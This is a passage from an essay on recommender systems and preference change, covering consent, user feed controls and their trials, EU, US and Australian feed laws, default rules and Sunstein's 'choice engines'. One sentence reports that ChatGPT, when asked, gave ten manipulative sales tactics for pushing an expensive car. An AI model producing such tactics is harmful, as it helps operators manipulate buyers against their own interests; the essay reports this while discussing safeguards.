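A third option is to ask what the person would have wanted if the system had done nothing. This removes much of the incentive to change people, but it also gives no credit for changing them for the better, which is the purpose of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot. It doesn't help Derek either, since his ambition was his own from the start. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a streaming service, because some title has to come first on the screen. Without this service, Maya would probably have spent the year on a different service.

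Carroll and colleagues examine eight standards and find a fault in each. A system that looks only one step ahead would leave sceptical Bob alone, but it would serve clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. They also propose a very cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the person, in every state of mind they could end up in, would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, this rule forbids any action. They remain fairly hopeful, because people help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of how to do it.

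They also point out that the same ratings can describe good or bad influence, depending on the situation. If Bob were a child who dreaded piano lessons and grew to love them, many people would want the system to press on. Ratings alone therefore can't show whether a change in someone's preferences was legitimate, so it may help to ask how the change came about.

### How the preference came about

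The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes a proposal about when a preference formed under unjust social pressure can support valid consent in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

In one of Pettigrew's cases, a man offers a visitor an ornament because he always wants other people to have what they want. He came to be this way because his family punished him whenever he sought anything for himself. His wish is genuine and he endorses it on reflection, yet Pettigrew thinks it would be somewhat wrong for the visitor to take the ornament. In another case, a patient agrees to risky surgery because everything around her, from school lessons to films, has taught her that only productive lives have value. Her consent also seems less than fully effective.

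Pettigrew contrasts these people with Holt, who never wanted children but has one because a partner and society make childlessness unpleasant. Raising the child changes Holt's mind. Holt used to find imaginative play dull and repetitive, but comes to see it as part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, even though unjust pressure led to the first.

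He argues that Holt's case is different because Holt formed the new preference by paying attention to parenthood itself. Holt was forced into contact with parenthood but then left to judge it. By contrast, a person who faces punishment for wanting the wrong things has little room to make up his own mind. The patient has that room but lacks resources, such as other ways of thinking about a good life.

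Maya's love of thrillers could have arisen in similar ways. She may have watched them and learned to enjoy how a good plot hides its clues. In that case her agreement to pay $60 for the channel counts as much as anyone's, even if autoplay started half the episodes. Or she may have kept up with a series because her colleagues mocked anyone who hadn't seen it, and persuaded herself that she liked it. Or the service may have shown her so little else that she has nothing to compare thrillers with. The company could partly fix this last problem by showing her a decent range of other programmes for a month before asking her to pay.

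An ordinary feed is far from the cases Pettigrew discusses, which all involve unjust social pressure. He leaves open what to say about pressure that is not social or not unjust. Nobody punishes Maya for watching a documentary, and she doesn't learn from a narrow home page that documentaries are worthless, so his argument gives at most a weak reason to doubt her consent to the thriller channel. It fits better if a teenager's feed repeats a cruel standard of beauty that she also meets at school, and then shows her an advert for a slimming product.

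It is also hard to say how much attention is enough. Typical users of the platform that Luo and colleagues studied watch about 120 videos a day for at least five seconds each. Holt's view of parenthood changed over a long time with a child, and five seconds of video is unlikely to change anyone's view in that way. Even close attention may not be enough if someone designed the object to hold a person's attention. A gambler can study a slot machine for years and come to love it, but few people would say he had made up his mind freely. Attention probably supports consent only when a person can also step back from what she is attending to.

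### Learning about oneself from a feed

The philosopher Étienne Brown shares some of these worries but is more hopeful about what recommendations can do for people. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) borrows Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires, such as Maya's wish that she wanted fewer late nights. He argues that people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse, and when they understand what those desires are.

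Brown thinks current recommender systems frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour. If someone watches a flashy video for twelve seconds, the software may show them more like it, even if they think such videos are a waste of time.

But recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The recommendations prompted her to think about her sexuality, but she reached the conclusion herself.

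Sometimes the question even helps create the desire. In another of Brown's examples, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents starts wanting to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Her new desire depends on a chance remark, yet it seems more her own than the old one.

People can also draw false conclusions about themselves from recommendations. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because her address is in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live. She wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her relatives as a result. Brown therefore wants services to explain which similarity a recommendation is based on. He also sees a risk in giving people too much control, because House would probably never have asked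 for a sapphic playlist.

House's case is persuasive partly because she could check the suggestion against feelings that Netflix had no part in. Maya has less independent experience to check against, since she got to know thrillers mainly through the service that now promotes more of them to her. She might learn more about her tastes from a few evenings of programmes that a friend picked than from another month of recommendations.

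Maya's taste for thrillers still counts, even if software introduced her to them. As Pettigrew says, nearly all preferences have outside influences. Maya may owe her love of jazz to her father's records and her dislike of opera to a school trip, but both preferences are hers. If she likes thrillers now, that is a good reason for the service to offer her some. But if her father played jazz at breakfast for ten years, her fondness for it would hardly prove that he had guessed her taste correctly. The company has much the same problem when it cites the number of thrillers she watches as proof that it predicted her taste.

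## Do settings and opt-outs leave the choice with the user?

Maya's viewing record can't show whether the company guessed her taste or helped form it, so she might do better to tell the company what she wants. Most large services now have settings for this. Whether these settings give her a real choice depends largely on what the company does with her selections.

### Four powers

Companies use the word "control" for several things. Maya might be able to refuse personalisation altogether, correct something the company has inferred about her, tell the software in her own words what she wants, or replace the ranking method.

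To refuse personalisation, Maya needs a tolerable alternative and a company that saves that choice. A social network can instead show the newest posts from accounts a person follows. Maya follows nobody on her streaming service, so the alternative might be thousands of titles in alphabetical order. Her right to refuse would then be of little use, as would a right to dismiss a supporter when nobody else is available.

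A user can correct an inference only if she can see it, and the correction has to last. If the company deletes "thrillers" from her list of interests but keeps using the records that put it there, the software could infer the same interest again within days.

Software has to interpret instructions given in words. "Nothing heavy tonight" could rule out murder stories, subtitles or anything longer than half an hour. Maya needs to see how the software interpreted her request and how long the request will stay in effect.

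Replacing the ranking method is the only one of these powers that can change the ranking's goal. If Maya removes thrillers from her interests, the service may still rank everything else by how long she is likely to watch. Replacing the method requires other methods to choose from and access to the posts or titles they would rank. Building a feed also takes effort, and Barua and colleagues note that few people do it even on platforms that allow it.

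### What Meta and TikTok offer

Facebook's Your Algorithm control lists interests that Meta has inferred from people's activity and lets them delete topics or add new ones. Since October 2026, they have also been able to type requests to a chatbot (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). A newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026).

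Instagram has a similar list. Meta first tested it on short videos in October 2025 and later extended it to the rest of the app, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can write a public post addressed to "Dear Algo" asking for more or less of something, and the request lasts three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* points out that Meta did not explain how it weighs these requests against other signals, or what it does when two requests conflict.

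A request that lasts three days is about right for someone who wants to follow a tennis final. Someone recovering from an eating disorder who wanted no posts about dieting would have to repeat the request, in public, about 120 times a year. She would do better with an older control, listed in Meta's *User Control*, that hides suggested posts containing words she chooses. The page also lists a "not interested" button, a 30-day pause on suggested posts, and a feed that shows the newest posts from followed accounts first.

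TikTok lets people adjust how much they see of broad topics and filter out keywords. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that TikTok openly tells people its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely. Someone who turns a topic down to the minimum could still easily miss this notice.

Most of these controls affect which subjects a user sees. At 23:15 Maya wants to stop but finds it hard, and she might have the same difficulty with a good documentary. Meta also offers reminders after a set amount of time and a sleep mode that silences notifications. Sleep mode would help if a notification had brought her back to the app, but not if she had never left.

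### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, imagines a person whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks the person reads everything about it. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. Suppose the person now asks for no more of these posts, and a month later opens an article on a new treatment. The company has to decide whether the click cancels the request.

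Such conflicts are not unusual. When Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022, Meta said that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer like it. Someone may be glad to have read about a friend's divorce but not want to see more posts about divorce.

Meta combines the instructions people write to Facebook with its existing signals, so an instruction counts as one more piece of evidence. Suppose a recommender adds one point to Maya's interest in thrillers each time she finishes one, and subtracts ten when she asks for fewer. If she still finishes two a week, the new points cancel out her request after five weeks. Nobody has told her that her request would expire, so she may conclude that the setting never worked.

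Services have good reasons to take later behaviour into account. People change their minds and forget old settings, so a service that obeyed every old instruction forever would eventually stop matching what its users want. People also make requests in a passing mood. A ban on thrillers after one bad night's sleep may not represent Maya's considered view any better than watching the third episode did.

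But the behaviour that cancels a request is often weak evidence that someone has changed her mind. Maya may have watched those thrillers because they were still near the top of her screen. Searching for a thriller by name would be much better evidence that she wanted to watch it, though she might not want others.

Trattner proposes treating different requests differently. Someone who asks to see less of a topic can expect the software to keep adjusting. But a pause for a month, or an exclusion until further notice, should last as long as the person was told it would, unless she deliberately changes it. Pausing suggested disaster videos should not remove a local newspaper she follows from her feed or prevent her from searching for its coverage.

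This seems right, and it gives the company a sensible way to use a person's later behaviour. If Maya has excluded thrillers and then searches for three in a week, the service could ask whether she still wants the exclusion. She would have to answer a question, but that would save the company from guessing. It should not ask every night, because repeated questions could wear down her refusal.

Trattner also wants companies to explain what will replace a topic that a person removes. The replacement may be the next most engaging topic, so a viewer who excluded thrillers because they kept her up could find her screen full of true crime.

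### Do the controls work?

The best-known test dates from 2022, when the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, analysed data from more than 20,000 YouTube users who had installed its browser extension. Asking YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and the "not interested" button prevented only 11%.

A later audit was more favourable. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick (2024) had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "not interested" removed 88% of the recommendations on that topic from the home page, but had little effect on the suggestions beside each video. In a survey of 300 adult users in the US, 44% did not know the button existed.

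The two results may be compatible. The automated accounts repeatedly rejected a single topic and did nothing that contradicted those rejections. Real people click once or twice and then keep watching, sometimes the same content they rejected. A control can therefore work well for a patient, consistent user while doing little for most people. Both tests predate Meta's written instructions, and their results may not apply to other platforms.

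### The Compass trial

Barua and colleagues designed Compass, a browser extension for YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts, for people who would never look for a settings page. Users enter topics they want to see more of or avoid. As they scroll, Compass prompts them to say whether particular videos fit what they meant, suggests new preferences when they dislike something, and summarises what they have been watching.

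Compass then has to change what YouTube recommends. If fewer than 6% of the videos in her feed over 48 hours match a topic she wants, the extension opens a background tab, searches for that topic, and watches and likes the results. YouTube's software treats this as her behaviour and adjusts its recommendations. Faking her behaviour was the most practical way to pass on her stated preference. If that fails, Compass inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos that match topics she wants to avoid.

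The researchers recruited 15 people through personal connections and word of mouth for a ten-day trial. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a stripped-down version where they could enter the same kinds of preferences but had to open a separate page to revise them or realign the feed. The researchers invited everyone to complete up to five half-hour sessions on a computer.

| Average per participant | Compass | Stripped-down version |
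|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed matching what they asked to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Background attempts to steer YouTube | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in usability. Together, the seven people with the stripped-down version refined a preference only once. One forgot the system existed and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". The groups created similar numbers of preferences, so the second group did not seem to care less about their feeds.

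The two groups did not, however, differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw. Compass users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison group's feeds improved faster from session to session, although they never caught up.

A trial this small can show very little about the size of the benefit. A rough calculation from the spread of results within each group gives a 95% range of about 10 to 48 percentage points for the difference in wanted content. The researchers assigned people to the groups alternately instead of at random, and recruited from a university population, mostly aged 18 to 24. They call their results suggestive rather than definitive.

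Some of the gap also follows from the design, because Compass asks people to refine their preferences and inserts videos that match them. Its users would be expected to refine more and see more matches. A video that matches "scientific fun facts" may still be dull. The trial is more informative about the comparison group. It suggests that people may hardly use a setting if they have to leave the feed to do so, even when they have just had it explained to them and are being paid to take part.

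Compass users mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants, and seldom expressed preferences about compulsive use or the pace of their feeds. Barua and colleagues suspect that prompts inside a feed draw attention to whatever is on the screen. Such prompts would help Maya get better thrillers but might not help her decide how many to watch.

More detailed controls might help. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mock-up of some. Sliders set how much the software should rely on a person's age and location, searches, clicks, declared interests or friends. Another control set whether recent or older behaviour should count for more. The participants welcomed having more influence, but because they were using a mock-up, they could not find out whether the sliders would improve their feed or whether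 they would still be adjusting them a month later.

### Laws on feeds

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them directly and easily. Under Article 38, the largest platforms and search engines must also offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. As Trattner notes, neither article gives people a general right to reset their feeds. Article 38 entitles users to refuse profiling-based recommendations, but not to correct an inference or bring in another company's ranking.

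The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over how Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling. Users had trouble finding these feeds, and both apps went back to the profiled feed when people reopened the app or moved to another section. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled in preliminary proceedings that this design broke the Digital Services Act. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to preserve people's choice, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

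The ruling addressed the most basic weakness of an opt-out. A person who has to refuse every time she opens an app will eventually forget or give up, and the company can then point to how few people use the alternative.

US states have concentrated on children. In 2024, New York and California passed laws against giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. The term broadly covers feeds that select posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. A feed can therefore meet the legal definition without any evidence that it is addictive. In September 2025, a federal appeals court rejected most of an industry challenge to the California law.

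These laws move the choice to a parent. A 16-year-old cannot approve a personalised feed herself, and she depends on her parents to refuse one she doesn't want. This is a mild form of substitute decision making, and many people who would object to it for adults think it reasonable for a child of ten.

Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, also gives adults a choice. Platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose either a feed of accounts they follow or an algorithmic feed as their default, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). This choice is a small part of the law, which mainly requires companies to prevent foreseeable harm. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of 5% of a company's global revenue. The opposition leader called the law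 a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028.

### Opt-in, opt-out or a required choice

Accounts of the Australian law differ on whether it makes algorithmic feeds opt-in or opt-out. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, writes that users will be able to opt out of them. Teach Us Consent, the group that campaigned for the change, had asked for recommendations to be opt-in and considers the law consistent with that. A notification offering a choice between two feeds is strictly neither, because neither feed is preselected. For anyone who dismisses the notification, it becomes an opt-in or an opt-out depending on which feed they then get.

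Suppose 700 of a platform's 1,000 users would prefer recommendations and 300 would prefer a feed of only the accounts they follow. Only one in ten users in each group ever changes a default. If the platform requires everyone to choose, 600 people answer carefully and the other 400, who have the same mix of preferences, press a button at random.

| Rule | People who get recommendations | People with the feed they don't want |
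|---|---|---|
| Recommendations unless the user opts out | 970 | 270 |
| Recommendations only if the user opts in | 70 | 630 |
| Required choice | 620 | 200 |

Here the opt-in leaves more than twice as many people with the wrong feed as the opt-out. The opt-in would still be the better rule if an unwanted stream of recommendations did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as an unwanted quiet feed. That is possible, since people can lose hours to recommendations but may only be bored by a quiet feed. If 700 people preferred the quiet feed instead, the opt-in would clearly be the better rule. A legislator who knows neither the preferences nor the harms has a good reason to make companies ask users to choose. But requiring a choice has only a small advantage in this example, and that advantage would disappear if many more people answered without thinking.

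The wording and layout of the question will also matter, as they do with cookie banners. The same button could be labelled "Keep your personalised experience" or "Let us choose posts using your data".

Before the law passed, the US government objected to "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems" as rigid design requirements. The final law, as Channel 4 News describes it, forces neither on users, so the objection applies better to what the campaigners first asked for.

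Trattner cites critics of a different kind, who think an on-off switch is the wrong remedy. The switch applies to all recommendations at once, so a person who wants to discover new musicians but avoid videos of disasters has to take both or neither. According to a text about Instagram in the Civic Tech Field Guide, the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of posts from accounts people never decided to follow. Someone who turns recommendations off may find very little left, and unknown artists would lose a way to reach her.

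A feed of followed accounts favours whoever posts most often if it shows the newest posts first. It may also include accounts that an algorithm led the person to follow, as in the experiment on X. A simple switch doesn't offer anything like the less toxic feed that Northwestern's researchers tested.

These criticisms show that a switch is not enough, but they are weaker arguments against having one. A regulator can easily check whether a feed contains only followed accounts, whereas checking whether "show less" works requires a baseline and weeks of observation. A working switch also gives the company a reason to improve its recommendations, because dissatisfied users can turn them off and still follow their friends. The sensible course is to require both a lasting way to refuse recommendations and more precise ways to correct them.

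### Choosing not to choose

Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) that making people choose can be a form of paternalism. People often prefer to leave a decision to someone else because they are busy, know too little about the subject, or don't want to be responsible for the result. If a government makes them decide anyway because it believes that deciding is good for them, it overrides their own judgment about how to use their time and attention.

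The objection has some force against a law that would make Maya configure her feeds. She might reasonably think the order of posts matters less than her job, her family or the thriller. A legislator who makes her think about it is deciding for her what deserves her attention. Ten such laws, even if each took only a minute of her time, would leave her with a series of prompts much like today's cookie banners.

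This argument is much weaker against a single question that Maya can skip. The question interferes very little, and the legislator may require it only to stop the company from treating her silence as agreement, not to improve her by making her deliberate. Sunstein himself suggests asking people whether they want to choose or would rather have the default, which would respect both preferences. On Maya's phone, this could be a third button labelled "decide for me".

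Someone still has to decide what that button does. A diner who lets a waiter choose her meal usually knows roughly what she is delegating, and she sees the result within half an hour. If Maya lets a company choose her feed, the company may earn more the longer she stays. Her choice not to choose deserves respect, but it doesn't give the company permission to use the default however it likes.

Trattner makes the related point that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. The Compass trial suggests that there may be many such people, even among those who have had the settings explained to them. Requiring them to choose doesn't protect them much either, if they press whichever button dismisses the question.

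People can disagree about which default is safe, since any default will suit some people and not others. One reasonable test is how easily a person would notice that the default was wrong for her. If a service stopped after every episode, a viewer who likes to fall asleep to an old comedy would be annoyed on the first night and could change the setting in a few seconds. If it keeps playing, Maya may not notice the problem until her alarm goes off, and by the next evening she may have forgotten that the setting exists.

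## May a machine steer people for their own good?

Someone has to pick a default for the many people who never open their settings. A company could try to pick the best default for each person, and its software may have enough data to make a decent guess. Cass Sunstein thinks such software could correct people's mistakes and still leave them free to choose.

### Choice engines

Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, defines a "choice engine" as a tool, usually online, that uses some information about a person to recommend what she should choose. A laptop buyer might enter a budget of $1,200 and a maximum weight of three pounds and get a short list, which only saves her time. Sunstein is more interested in engines that make up for missing information or bias, for example by recommending a car that a buyer would have ignored because she gives too little thought to fuel.

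He wants personal recommendations because measures aimed at everyone often affect the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to influence people with good self-control more than people without it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. A recommendation engine could in principle leave alone the people who don't need help.

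Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice partly on the ground that people know their own situation better than any official does. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) makes the philosophical case that an engine can respect this freedom by fitting its advice to the person and keeping every option open.

Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves", but the test doesn't specify when they should judge. Maya might approve of a third episode at 23:15 and regret it at breakfast. Thaler and Sunstein partly fill this gap by describing bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On this reading, the judge is a hypothetical, improved Maya. Sunstein also treats freedom of choice as a presumption that a large enough loss of welfare can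 outweigh.

### A car worth $404 more

Suppose Maya is choosing between two cars that she likes equally. One costs $1,000 more but saves $200 of fuel a year for eight years. At a discount rate of 3%, those savings are worth about $1,404 today, so the efficient car would leave her about $404 better off. But she counts all future savings at only 60% of their value, or about $842, so she buys the cheaper car. Economists call this "present bias".

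Real car buyers may give too little weight to future fuel costs. Sunstein cites a study in which buyers, after misstated fuel-economy figures were corrected, treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents. But he also cites studies in which buyers responded strongly to petrol prices, and he accepts that researchers have to demonstrate present bias, not just assert it.

An engine that recommends the efficient car could do so in at least four ways.

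| Response | What it assumes about Maya | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Telling her what the fuel savings are worth | She lacks the figure and would use it sensibly. | She reads a line she did not need. |
| Ranking the efficient car first | She will compare the cars but pays most attention to the top of the list. | She may overlook a car that suits her better. |
| Filling in the order form with it | She would pick it on reflection, and would change the form if she disagreed. | She may get the wrong car because she was busy or trusted the form. |
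| Hiding the cheaper car | She would choose badly even with good advice, and has no good reason to want the other car. | She loses a car she had reason to prefer, and may never find out. |

Telling someone the facts is the most respectful response, but it may not change what they do. Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel explained fuel savings to car buyers, using comparisons such as trips to Hawaii, and made them pass a quiz to show they understood. The information had no significant effect on what they bought.

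Hiding the cheaper car would certainly change what people buy, but making the efficient car the default could help them more. Suppose 60 of 100 buyers are like Maya, and the other 40 value the cheaper car's legroom and acceleration at $1,000. Each of these 40 would lose $596 by getting the efficient car. If the engine hides the cheaper car, the first group gains a total of $24,240 and the second loses $23,840, so the average buyer gains $4. If the engine instead makes the efficient car the default, and 45 of the first group but only four of the second keep it, the average gain is about $158.

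The default does better here because most people who have a good reason to refuse it do so. If it mainly affected people who needed the legroom but were too busy to refuse, it would do more harm than good. Similarly, a calorie label can mostly worry people who already eat well.

### Which preference is the true one?

Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, doubt that anyone steering people has the knowledge to do it well. In the car example, a buyer who has to borrow at 17% would value the fuel savings at about $841, almost exactly Maya's figure, and would be right to refuse. Someone steering both buyers could not tell from their purchases that only Maya is making a mistake.

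The engine could ask about loans, but other facts are harder to obtain. If someone is patient on Monday and impatient on Tuesday, the engine can't tell from that which day she got it right. Biases can also offset each other. A person who cares too little about the future may still work hard because she overestimates the rewards, and correcting only her overconfidence would make her give up. People differ in the direction of their biases, too. In one study that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29% of people were biased towards the present in decisions about money, but 37% were biased towards the future. An engine that urged everyone to be more patient would worsen more people's biases than it corrected.

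People's own methods of self-control are also easy to misread. Someone whose diet allows dessert only at weekends may seem to break it every Saturday. Maya might likewise allow herself a late night on Fridays.

Personalisation partly answers Rizzo and Whitman's criticism of policies that treat everyone alike, such as fuel-economy standards. A recommendation engine can at least take into account how much each buyer drives and whether she needs the legroom. But more data about a buyer won't settle whether the engine should serve her patient preferences or her impatient ones.

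In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that there may be no true preference to find. In one experiment, students valued a coffee mug at $7.12 when they already owned it and were asked to sell, but at $3.12 when they could choose between a mug and cash. The experiment doesn't show which price is mistaken, even though the gap looks irrational.

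They also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. He can work out exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't make either one better overall, he may still feel like taking whatever is at the front, and that would not be a reasoning error. A manager who wants to arrange the counter according to Joe's hidden preference would then have no such preference to follow.

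This is a strong objection to the idea that everyone has an inner self that would choose flawlessly without bias, but it is weaker against modest steering. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. Maya's case is just as clear, but only because the example stipulates that she likes both cars equally, which a real recommendation engine could seldom establish.

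A person's actual judgments can also supply a standard. If Maya plans to watch one episode, cares about her sleep and regrets the third episode most mornings, we can conclude that the third episode is usually a mistake without imagining what an ideal version of her would choose. This evidence supports helping her stop, but the cafeteria manager has no comparable evidence about Joe.

### The operator's interests and the engine's mistakes

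A car dealer could use the same engine to sell whichever car earns the largest commission. Suppose that is a third car, which saves as much fuel as the efficient one but costs $1,500 more than the cheapest. Buying it would leave Maya $96 worse off. Yet the dealer could use the engine to label it "Best for you" and show her, truthfully, that it would save $1,600 in fuel over eight years.

Sunstein takes this danger seriously. He asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it gave him ten tactics and some remarks on ethics. One tactic was to show buyers luxury models first so that the target price seemed modest. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) add in *Algorithmic Harm* that personalisation can help consumers in many ways but also makes it easier to harm those who are poorly informed or biased.

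Sunstein therefore wants legal safeguards, possibly including limits on hidden fees and on options that are clearly worse than another. Such rules would help with crude cases, but a dealer could get round the limit on worse options by adding heated seats to the third car, since some buyers might want them. Requiring the operator to disclose its commission and letting buyers run their details through a rival engine would be more useful.

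An engine can also serve the wrong goal when nobody stands to profit. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life rather than by its quality. The paper treats this as a return of paternalism, because the values came from the people who built the system. A patient who would give up two months of life to avoid constant nausea could follow the ranking without learning that it did not account for her priorities.

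The engine may also be biased itself. Sunstein cites 2023 research that found ChatGPT shared some human biases, and he warns that AI could have others that nobody has named yet. Current models may well differ. This objection is easier to deal with than the others, because a tester can put the same question to an engine a thousand times with the options in a different order. But an engine's bias could affect everyone who uses it, whereas a car salesman's affects only his own customers.

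### Losing practice

In his essay for the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord argues that the greatest danger of choice engines is that they work. Mill thought people should choose for themselves both because they know their own circumstances and because choosing develops their judgment, as exercise develops a muscle. Someone who follows good recommendations for ten years still has the right to refuse them, but she may no longer have the judgment to know when she should.

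McCord also worries about who defines the unbiased chooser. If the engine's designers decide what counts as a bias, and Maya follows the engine for years, she may come to approve of its advice much as Bob came to approve of the conspiracy theories, and the engine would then pass Sunstein's test.

As evidence, McCord cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams taken without it. Rizzo and Whitman cite another in which people who practised self-control for two weeks became better at it in an unrelated area. These findings make the worry about losing practice plausible, but the students were supposed to be learning the material, whereas most car buyers only want a car and buy one too rarely to become good at choosing. Losing practice matters more in choices through which people discover what they care about, such as choosing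 a career. For those choices, an engine could ask a person to rank her priorities before it recommends anything.

### Trials of limits and payments

The best evidence on steering people for their own benefit comes from social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 for *Digital Addiction* (2021) and installed an app on their phones to record their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

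A randomly chosen group of participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed, and most participants could not reopen it immediately. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits to the end. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

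Another randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. Outside pressure therefore seems to have improved people's habits for at least six weeks, which is relevant to the worry about practice.

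The researchers then used a model to estimate how much social media use is due to poor self-control. They took the 22 minutes as the immediate effect of removing that problem. Because using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, the effect would grow over time, and they estimated that use would eventually fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade. The researchers also counted as excess any use that people would not have chosen in advance, so someone who trusts her spontaneous choices more than her plans could reject the estimate.

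The effect of poor self-control varies widely between people. In a policy paper also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that it accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so a single rule would suit few of them. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019 would have set a default limit of 30 minutes a day on social media. The average participant used the six apps for about 155 minutes a day and, by the model's estimate, would have used them for about 107 with perfect self-control. If left in place, a 30-minute limit would cut the average participant's use far below that level.

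The benefits were also modest. People with limits lost less sleep to their phones and were less likely to use them longer than they intended. Their overall well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and the paid group's rose by 0.09. The study took place early in the pandemic, and its participants were not typical of American adults. The surveys also guided them through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, whereas few people use the limits that most phones already offer.

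Steering that people didn't ask for has had more mixed results. Turning off autoplay reduced daily Netflix viewing by about as many minutes as the limits reduced social media use. But nighttime use rose when the Chinese video platform promoted celebrities' bedtime reminders. Home energy reports save people money on average, yet Sunstein notes that some customers would pay not to receive them.

### Asking to be stopped

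A limit that Maya sets herself avoids much of the dispute about true preferences, because she has told the software which of her wishes counts. *Ecological Engineering* argues that such restrictions are not really paternalistic if they help people pursue goals they already hold. It applies this argument to policies as well as to private arrangements, which goes rather far, since a government can easily mistake its own goals for its citizens'. The argument is much more convincing when the person has requested the restriction.

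When Maya asks the service at 22:30 to stop after one episode and at 23:15 to carry on, her earlier request doesn't fully settle what it should do. If it carries on at once, her limit was only a suggestion. But if it always refuses, it may lock her out on a night when a friend has come round to watch, and she may never set a limit again.

Allcott and colleagues tested a compromise by randomly assigning people different limits. Some people could override their limits immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend them at all. The idea behind the wait is that temptation fades quickly, so people judge more calmly when deciding what to do in a few minutes than what to do now. The built-in tools from Apple and Google mostly allow an immediate override, and the researchers say it is still an open question how much friction is right.

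A short wait seems right for Maya. It lets her change her mind, but not on impulse after a cliffhanger, and she could choose its length in advance. Her request should also expire, perhaps after a month, so that she isn't held in June to a resolution she made in January.

### How much is at stake

The case for steering someone who hasn't asked depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In the car example, hiding the cheaper car leaves a buyer like Maya $404 better off and a buyer who wants the legroom $596 worse off. It helps on average only if at least 60% of buyers are like her, and a recommendation engine would seldom have good enough evidence of that.

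Suppose a man tries to send $20,000 to a stranger, and his bank's software holds the payment for an hour and warns him about fraud. If the payment is genuine, the wait costs him perhaps $5 worth of trouble. If it is a scam, the hold could save him $20,000. The hold would be worthwhile on average even if only one in 4,000 such payments were a scam.

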